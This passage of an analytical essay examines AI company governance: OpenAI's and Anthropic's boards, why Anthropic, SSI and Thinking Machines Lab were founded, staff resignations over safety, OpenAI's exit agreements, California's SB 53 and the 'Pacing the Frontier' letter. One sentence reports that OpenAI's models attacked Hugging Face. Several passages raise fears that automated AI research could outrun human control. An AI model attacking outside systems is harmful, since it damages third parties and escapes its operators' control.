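The most helpful change at OpenAI is that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release without dismissing anyone. The 2023 board took the most drastic step available when it dismissed Sam Altman, and this gave staff an obvious person to rally around. Employees are much less likely to resign together over a six-week delay. The 2025 settlement's rule that the mission comes first on safety issues also makes the directors harder to challenge in court, although no lawsuit defeated the 2023 board.

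OpenAI's employees can still leave. They still hold valuable shares, and more companies want their skills than in 2023. OpenAI also still needs vast amounts of computing power from others. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are not really more constrained than those of 2023, but he and Reiter doubt that the current directors will provoke another crisis soon. The companies presumably chose them partly because they would behave differently, and directors know that engineers might take an abandoned project to a competitor.

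At Anthropic, the four directors elected by the trust could in theory dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But he would be in a far stronger position than Altman was, because the trustees could not remove him from the board, and he and his co-founders control most of the general votes.

Anthropic's listing also changed who can use the kill switch that Fried and Reiter praised. They described it as a power of investors, but it now seems to belong to the founders and employees acting together. At OpenAI, a popular chief executive and a loyal staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. A similar alliance at Anthropic might be able to defeat the trustees by voting.

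Anthropic gets computing power from both Amazon and Google, so neither has quite as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. But if the board held back a profitable model for a year, Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing commitments, which would put pressure on the board even if suppliers made no threats.

Public trading may weaken one of the pressures that OpenAI's staff felt in 2023, because employees who can sell shares on an exchange do not depend on a single private sale that might collapse. But they can also see the share price fall within minutes of a boardroom dispute, so a listing could just as easily make them panic sooner.

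### Influence without open conflict

Famous boardroom fights are a biased sample, because outsiders rarely hear about the disputes that directors win quietly. The best example comes from Ben & Jerry's. According to the board's account in a later lawsuit, the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that this would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. The account describes the kind of influence that the founders had wanted. A board that prevented a few harmful decisions over two decades could have done a lot of good before its relationship with the owner collapsed.

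Executives may also change a plan before anyone objects, because they expect the directors to reject a reckless release. Fried, despite his criticism, expects something like this at Anthropic. He told Gioino that guardians "push things in a certain direction, but they can't go too far". Even limited pressure could matter if it led to an extra month of testing or a stronger safeguard.

Companies controlled by foundations or trusts offer some further support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research that found foundation-owned firms do relatively well financially and appear to benefit society. Fried and Reiter reply that the best-known examples face much milder conflicts between mission and profit. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey uses its income to support a school, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk needs profits to pay for research.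 Both missions depend on the company's commercial success, whereas OpenAI's might require giving up an enormously profitable product.

The case for quiet influence is plausible, and Zico Kolter's testimony that his OpenAI committee twice requested delays gives it some direct support. But outsiders cannot always tell a board with great influence from one with none. OpenAI and Anthropic could show the difference by publishing, after a reasonable interval, which releases their directors questioned and what the executives changed as a result.

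## Why did founders leave rivals to start their own companies?

The founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab came mostly from OpenAI, and the leaders of all three had grown to distrust its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their other reasons differed. Anthropic's founders worried about safety but had also fought over authority and credit. Ilya Sutskever says he started SSI to pursue a research idea. Mira Murati, who started Thinking Machines Lab, said when she left OpenAI that she wanted time to explore.

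### Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. It said their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei had told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI, and Sam Altman said he looked forward to years of collaboration. The announcement didn't mention a dispute, but companies rarely mention disputes when they announce departures.

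Amodei gave a fuller explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He wanted a cautious, honest company where safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting", and he thought it more productive to start one than to keep arguing. He rejected two popular theories, that his group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and that it disliked commercialization. His own team had built GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's first commercial product, and he had helped to commercialize it, but he objected to how OpenAI approached commercialization. By June 2026, he put it more briefly, telling Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust (Business Today, 2026).

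The Microsoft deal seems to have mattered more than his denial suggests. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the New Yorker drew on memos Amodei and Sutskever compiled at OpenAI. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands before the 2019 deal, and the first was to keep the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, which could have stopped OpenAI from joining with a rival to keep the promise. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman does not remember this exchange.

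Amodei stayed for about 18 months after that, so the deal was not the immediate cause of his departure. His two accounts are compatible if he objected to the hidden term but not to Microsoft's money. The memos are better evidence than the interviews because he compiled them before he had a rival company to promote.

The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed people at both companies for a 2026 article, republished by To Vima, and found older and more personal quarrels. In 2017, Greg Brockman suggested selling AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason and considered quitting. The next year he agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman.

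Other disputes were about status. Amodei kept Brockman off the GPT language project, felt Altman underplayed his contributions, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

Sutskever remembered even larger demands. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit. In a memo two years earlier, he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He thought these conditions were unfair, though he admitted he did not know them precisely. He was hardly neutral, since he was chief scientist and would have lost much of his authority if someone else ran all the research.

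The desire for power and concern for safety are hard to separate as motives, because a researcher who thinks careless leaders could cause a catastrophe has as much reason to want control of the research as one who is merely ambitious. The best evidence that Amodei wanted a different kind of company, and not just a different boss, is a memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He contrasted "market" companies, such as OpenAI, with "public good" companies that would do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

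Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives safety more weight. In Hao's account, Amodei took the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation very seriously, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity. Hao adds that Anthropic later leaned into the contrast with OpenAI. The Journal reported that the strategy inside Anthropic is to be the "healthy alternative". That brand gives Anthropic a commercial reason to talk about the safety dispute and not the one about Obama.

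### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever resigned in May 2024, six months after he voted to remove Altman. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Jan Leike, who led a long-term safety team with him, followed within hours. Sutskever wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under its leaders. In a farewell reproduced in *OpenAI Exodus*, Brockman credited him with a key role in laying the company's foundations. A month later, Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

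Sutskever's later testimony is hard to reconcile with that confidence. At the 2026 trial, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

But when Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in the deposition why he had left, he said that he "had a big new vision" better suited to a new company. He said SSI's purpose was to do "a new and different kind of research". Neither answer mentioned safety or Altman. The answers may have been incomplete, because SSI guards its ideas closely.

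Sutskever's reaction to a proposed merger also suggests he wanted more than a safer leader. On the weekend after the 2023 firing, OpenAI's directors discussed letting Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The other directors were much more supportive than Sutskever, who was "very unhappy". Asked why, he said he "just didn't want to".

Sutskever still owned OpenAI stock worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial. Criticising the company could have cost him money, which makes his criticism more credible, although he also runs a competitor. Most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo about Altman came from Murati, which weakens it. He admitted that he had not checked its claims with several of the people it named, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

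### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched her company the following February with a group that included several former colleagues. At launch, the company promised to make AI easier to understand and customise. Safety was one of several commitments, whereas SSI had put it in the company's name.

Murati had doubts about Altman by 2023, when she told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to Hao's reporting, cited by Fortune (2025). In recorded testimony for the OpenAI trial, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). She also said he had undermined her as technology chief.

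One of Murati's complaints was directly about safety. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release (Peters, *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied*). Sutskever's memo describes a similar episode, but he heard about it from her, so the memo is not independent confirmation. Altman rejected the trial testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

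The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She worked for him for another ten months after his return. She may have thought that OpenAI's collapse would be worse than his leadership, but her conduct makes it hard to describe her departure as a protest about safety.

### The motives compared

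| Motive | Amodei | Sutskever | Murati |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of release | Mostly others' accounts; he asked for a more cautious approach | Mostly others' accounts | Testified about a safety review, not about pace |
| Commercial deals | Objected to Microsoft's veto, but denies leaving over the deal | Designed SSI to avoid product pressure | Little evidence |
| Distrust of Altman | His own memos and interviews | Sworn testimony | Sworn testimony |
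| Rivalry over direction or authority | Journal interviews and Sutskever's deposition | Testified that Altman told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run | Testified that Altman undermined her role |
| Wish to run a company | Said people with a vision should go and carry it out | Said his vision suited a new company | Said she wanted to explore on her own |

The founders have said little to support the popular story that they left because OpenAI was moving too fast. Even Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, described the Amodeis' reason as a disagreement about how to run an AI start-up given the pace and risks of the technology, which is not quite the same as objecting to how fast OpenAI released its products.

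The evidence that the founders distrusted Altman is much stronger. Amodei left OpenAI three years before its board fired Altman, so his complaints about Altman independently support those of Sutskever and Murati.

### Governance at the new companies

Anthropic's founders planned almost from the start for outsiders to elect part of the board. SSI and Thinking Machines Lab have announced nothing similar.

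SSI was founded on a business plan with one goal, one product and a promise to "scale in peace", as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounted in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

For two years, SSI released no product, as it had promised. Investors valued it at $32 billion anyway, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake, and SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The investment was reportedly $5 billion (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever*). That may be somewhat high, because Globes' *SSI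 could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total fundraising at $7 billion, of which it had raised more than $3 billion by late 2025.

By late August, investors were hinting that SSI's first model was imminent. Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. That is a respectable safety argument, but it also shows that the founders could revise their original promise, and no outside body is known to have the power to hold them to it.

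The voting terms at Thinking Machines Lab, a public benefit corporation, are private, but press reports in 2025 described an arrangement that let Mira Murati outvote the rest of her board. A year later, she nevertheless argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

Both companies have since lost co-founders. Gross left SSI for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta that October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI in July after months of severe illness (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). According to the Russian journalist Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь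 $5 млрд*, a third of Thinking Machines' team has left, although the company has been preparing to raise money at a $40 billion valuation.

Weng's illness shows that people don't always leave a company because they object to it. But three co-founders returned to OpenAI within two years of the launch, so they evidently did not consider OpenAI too reckless to work for. Anthropic has been much more stable, and all seven of its co-founders still share control of its special founders' stock.

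### Does leaving over safety make the new company safer?

Many people assume that a company whose founders left a rival over safety must be safer than that rival. For this to follow, four things have to be true:

1. The founders left largely because of safety.
2. They were right that the rival was taking unnecessary risks.
3. They knew how to do better.
4. They continued to do better when their own company came under the same pressures.

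The first is reasonably well supported for Anthropic, less so for SSI and poorly for Thinking Machines Lab. The second is plausible, but the testimony is mostly about Altman's honesty, and a dishonest executive can still run a company that tests its models well. Anthropic's founders have a good claim to the third, because Amodei's group at OpenAI had worked on training models from human feedback and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

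The fourth is the weakest, because even sincere founders can give way later. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amodei has acknowledged how hard it is to balance safety against commercial pressure. In his deposition, Sutskever said he expected that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would very likely be someone skilled at wielding power, and he thought it would be very hard for a "saint" to get there.

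OpenAI is a counterexample to the idea that starting a new company resolves safety concerns about a rival. Its founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AGI safely, and within five years some of its senior staff had similar doubts about OpenAI. Musk also left OpenAI and later accused it of betraying its mission, but his own company, xAI, quietly gave up its public-benefit status in 2024.

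Comparing the new company with its rival can also mislead, because the rival loses the influence of the cautious people who left. The new company may be safer than its rival partly because the rival has become more dangerous. It also adds a competitor. Amodei replies that a successful company with better practices causes a "race to the top", in which others copy it and it does not matter who wins. That justifies the departure only if the copying does more good than the harm caused by the extra competition and OpenAI's loss of cautious staff.

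## What do staff resignations over speed and safety show?

Staff resignations are good evidence that some well-informed people came to distrust how their employers were developing AI, but much weaker evidence about which company is safer. Most people who leave say nothing in public, those who have spoken gave many different reasons, and until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten to take away the shares of departing staff who refused to promise silence.

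The table lists 13 of the best-known departures. It omits the people who left to found the rival companies described in the previous section. The last column shows whether each person complained publicly about the speed of AI development.

| Date | Person | Company and role | Stated reason | Cited speed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google, researcher | Wanted to discuss AI's dangers freely | Not as his reason |
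| February 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI, safety researcher | New products came before safety | Partly |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly near AGI | Yes |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of long-term safety | New products came before safety | Partly |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI, co-founder | Wanted to focus on alignment research, at Anthropic | No |
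| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, policy adviser | Wanted to publish and speak independently | No |
| November 2024 | Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher | Gave no single reason, but said the pace terrified him | Yes |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | xAI, co-founder | Wanted to fund safety research and start-ups | No |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of a safeguards research team | Found it hard to let values govern actions; wanted to write | No |
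| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, head of robotics | A hurried agreement with the US military | Only about the agreement |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems | No public reason reported | No reason reported |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, researcher | Both his employers were racing to superintelligence | Yes |

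Only Kokotajlo, Adler and Coxon clearly objected to speed. Leike and Saunders made a closely related complaint, because a company that puts launches first leaves less time for safety work. The other resignations cannot fairly count as protests against speed, although press accounts often group them all together.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Leike was the most senior of the critics. He and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time and had reached a breaking point. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint repeated in 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026). He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had promised to provide. Sam Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more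 to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic within the month.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. Saunders, who had worked under Leike, compared the company to the builders of the Titanic. Both men spoke more about the company's attitude than about any particular model.

Brundage's criticism was milder. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He left to publish without a company's constraints and to be seen as independent. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and it broke up the team he had led. Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left two months earlier. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, but his complaint was about the whole industry.

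Schulman's exit shows that a move from OpenAI to Anthropic is not always a protest. He went to Anthropic to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and said that a lack of support for this work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He may have said this out of tact, but he stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Thinking Machines Lab.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

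On May 17, 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an unusually harsh agreement. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed.

Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a general release could lose their vested equity. Companies often grant shares that employees earn gradually. Shares "vest" once earned, and employees ordinarily keep them after leaving. OpenAI's papers gave departing staff 60 days to sign the release and let the company cancel the vested units of anyone who did not. Other terms let OpenAI exclude former employees from its organised share sales, which were almost the only way to turn the units into cash because the company was private.

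Kokotajlo refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he put at some 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also dropped the non-criticism clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless those promises were mutual.

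Anthropic had a smaller version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it and to raise safety concerns. That October, Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

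The dispute changes what an outsider can infer from a former OpenAI employee's silence. Before May 2024, a silent former employee might have been content or protecting most of their savings. Silence has been somewhat more informative since then, though former employees still have ordinary confidentiality duties, and those who own shares in the company still avoid offending it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

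On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, while Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name.

They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

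- no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and no retaliation through an employee's vested pay
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the company satisfies only part of the second principle, because the signatories wanted a route that executives did not control.

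### Whistleblower protection in California

California turned part of this programme into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk, defined roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also protects covered employees who report that a company has broken the law's safety rules.

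An employee can report to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with power to investigate. An employee who is then punished need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

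Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep the accused official out of the briefing.

These rules are useful but cover few people. A "covered employee" is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, probably falls outside that definition. The law also does not protect a social media post or an interview with a journalist, and a general objection to racing may not count as a specific danger. Employees outside the definition can still use California's older whistleblower law, but only if they suspect a legal violation.

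Companies' own channels go further in some respects. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns allows anonymous reports, and Anthropic lets staff anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, but it did so only after the scandal over its exit papers. Outsiders rarely learn how many reports a channel receives or what executives do about them, so a good written policy is weak evidence that staff trust it.

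### The resignations of 2026

Sharma left Anthropic in February with a public letter that described a world "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organisation, but he gave no example. He also said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. The letter is equally consistent with serious trouble at Anthropic and with a thoughtful person wanting a different life.

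Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot their fears and beliefs, and that advertising would create a strong incentive to exploit that record. OpenAI said advertisements would not influence answers. In March, Kalinowski objected that OpenAI had announced its military agreement before defining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI answered that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both complaints concern how people use AI and are much more specific than Sharma's.

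When Heidecke left in July, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president for research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shrunk. Chen presented the reorganisation as a way to involve safety staff earlier in decisions. It could do that, or it could leave safety researchers answering to someone whose main task is to ship better models. Heidecke has not publicly blamed the reorganisation for his departure.

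His exit attracted attention because others had preceded it. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) placed it in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. Business Insider counted eight leaders of safety-focused teams who had left in recent years. This count is more informative than the total number of resignations because OpenAI has had few such posts. Repeated turnover disrupts the work even if all eight left for innocent reasons.

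#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He posted that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

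*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon's argument was narrower than his slogan. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

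Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore evidence about the incentives he saw and what he expects from them, but not evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

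The replies from people who stayed may be more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly heading toward one. An employee has little to gain from admitting this about his own field.

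In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. Paddo concluded that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, which is nearly right. They seem to agree that the danger is severe, but they disagree about whether a cautious company reduces it by staying in the race, which is also a factual question. Coxon's four months at Anthropic gave him no special ability to answer it, and Amodei has an enormous financial interest in one of the answers.

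### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many employees share some of Coxon's worries without resigning. On July 28, 2026, six weeks before he left, he and more than 1,100 other AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

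The signatories' one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. These might include ways to verify that a rival had slowed down. The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

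In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The last column of the table uses a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Rough share of the employer's staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
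| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

The total kept rising, and Willison gave it as 1,324 a few days later. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was at first missing from the signatories' employers. By July 30, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) included it, so at least one xAI employee had probably signed in the meantime.

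The staff shares are rough estimates because Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. His figure for Google was about 10,200, far below the company's total workforce, but at least one signatory came from its cloud business, so the true share for Google DeepMind could be lower than 1.9%.

Such errors would not erase Anthropic's lead, but the lead has several possible explanations. Anthropic's staff may worry more. They may also have found it easier to sign because Amodei and several other co-founders had done so. Some may have felt they were expected to sign.

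The letter was also unusually safe to sign. Notebookcheck reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it after publication. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so OpenAI employees who signed it were not defying their employer.

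A tougher statement from October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found six current Anthropic employees among the signatories, five from Google DeepMind, four from OpenAI and none from Meta or xAI. No leader of those companies had signed. Some of the later growth in staff signatures must reflect new alarm, since OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face shortly before the 2026 letter, but much of it is probably because that letter asked for less. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence, complained that the new letter was still "softpedaling" the danger.

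### How much a resignation proves

A resignation deserves more weight if the person had relevant inside knowledge, gave up something valuable and made a claim that others can check. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, which makes it hard to believe that he was exaggerating for effect. Leike ran the team he was describing, and his claim about computing power was specific enough for journalists to investigate.

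The evidence on whether Coxon had a financial motive is mixed. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though nobody has published their value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, as Mills noted. But he criticised both companies, and would have attacked only Anthropic if he were trying to enrich himself. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he was not recruiting for a rival.

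Staff who give up money to resign show that they are sincere, but they may still be wrong. Colleagues with the same information disagree about whether their work makes the world safer, and those who believe it does have little reason to resign.

The number of safety resignations depends partly on whom a company hires, since staff who don't worry about catastrophe won't resign over it. The shortage of such resignations at Meta is therefore almost no evidence in its favour. OpenAI recruited many safety researchers and then lost some of them amid public criticism, which is worse than keeping them but may still be better than never recruiting any.

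Resignations also depend on where else staff can work. An OpenAI researcher who thinks the company is careless can move to Anthropic, keep a high salary and continue the same research, but an Anthropic researcher with the same complaint has no obviously safer frontier company to join. Anthropic could therefore have fewer public departures even if its staff were just as unhappy.

Personal quarrels are harder to detect from outside. Someone who has lost an argument, a promotion or a team may sincerely come to see the company as reckless. Other employees leave because they are worried but give a polite reason, to protect friendships and future work. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, took care to say that Google had acted very responsibly.

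The public cases are few. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts yearly turnover among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 engineers would lose 900 a year. Nine of the 13 people in the table at the start of this section left OpenAI, over almost two and a half years. That is too few to tell whether people leave OpenAI over safety more often than they leave other companies for that reason.

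### Movement between companies

Data on ordinary departures avoid the bias toward famous cases, but they don't include people's reasons for leaving. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through a large database, published figures on AI companies in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

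Anthropic retained staff only slightly better than DeepMind, which is part of a conventional corporation. SignalFire's researchers also expected some of the movement because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". A larger company has more people who could leave, so a lopsided flow between two companies partly reflects their difference in size.

Newer data come from Zeki, a British firm that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from 12 in early 2023 to about two by the third quarter of 2026.

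These ratios exaggerate the differences in loyalty, because a fast-growing company hires many people whether or not anyone leaves. Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Its figures put average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. For every 100 such staff at the start of a year, the approximate number who left is the net growth divided by the hiring ratio minus one:

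Anthropic: 152 ÷ (22 − 1) ≈ 7

OpenAI: 97 ÷ (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21

On this estimate, OpenAI lost people at about three times Anthropic's rate. The calculation mixes a multi-year average with ratios for a single year, so only the broad difference is reliable. That difference suggests that Anthropic is better at keeping researchers, which might help its safety work, but people stay for money as well as principle. Anthropic's staff had good reason to stay for a stock market listing that would let them sell shares.

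Departures from DeepMind show how badly data on job moves can mislead anyone looking for safety protests. A quarter of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the departures coincided with stricter limits on publishing research. Staff also described frustration with Google's position in the AI race, which suggests that some wanted their employer to go faster.

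## Have safety-focused companies accepted delay or loss for safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up revenue or time for safety, but usually in ways that also helped them commercially. Neither has committed to holding back its research for long while competitors continue. The lack of such a commitment matters more as AI systems take over AI research, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

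### The argument for building at the frontier

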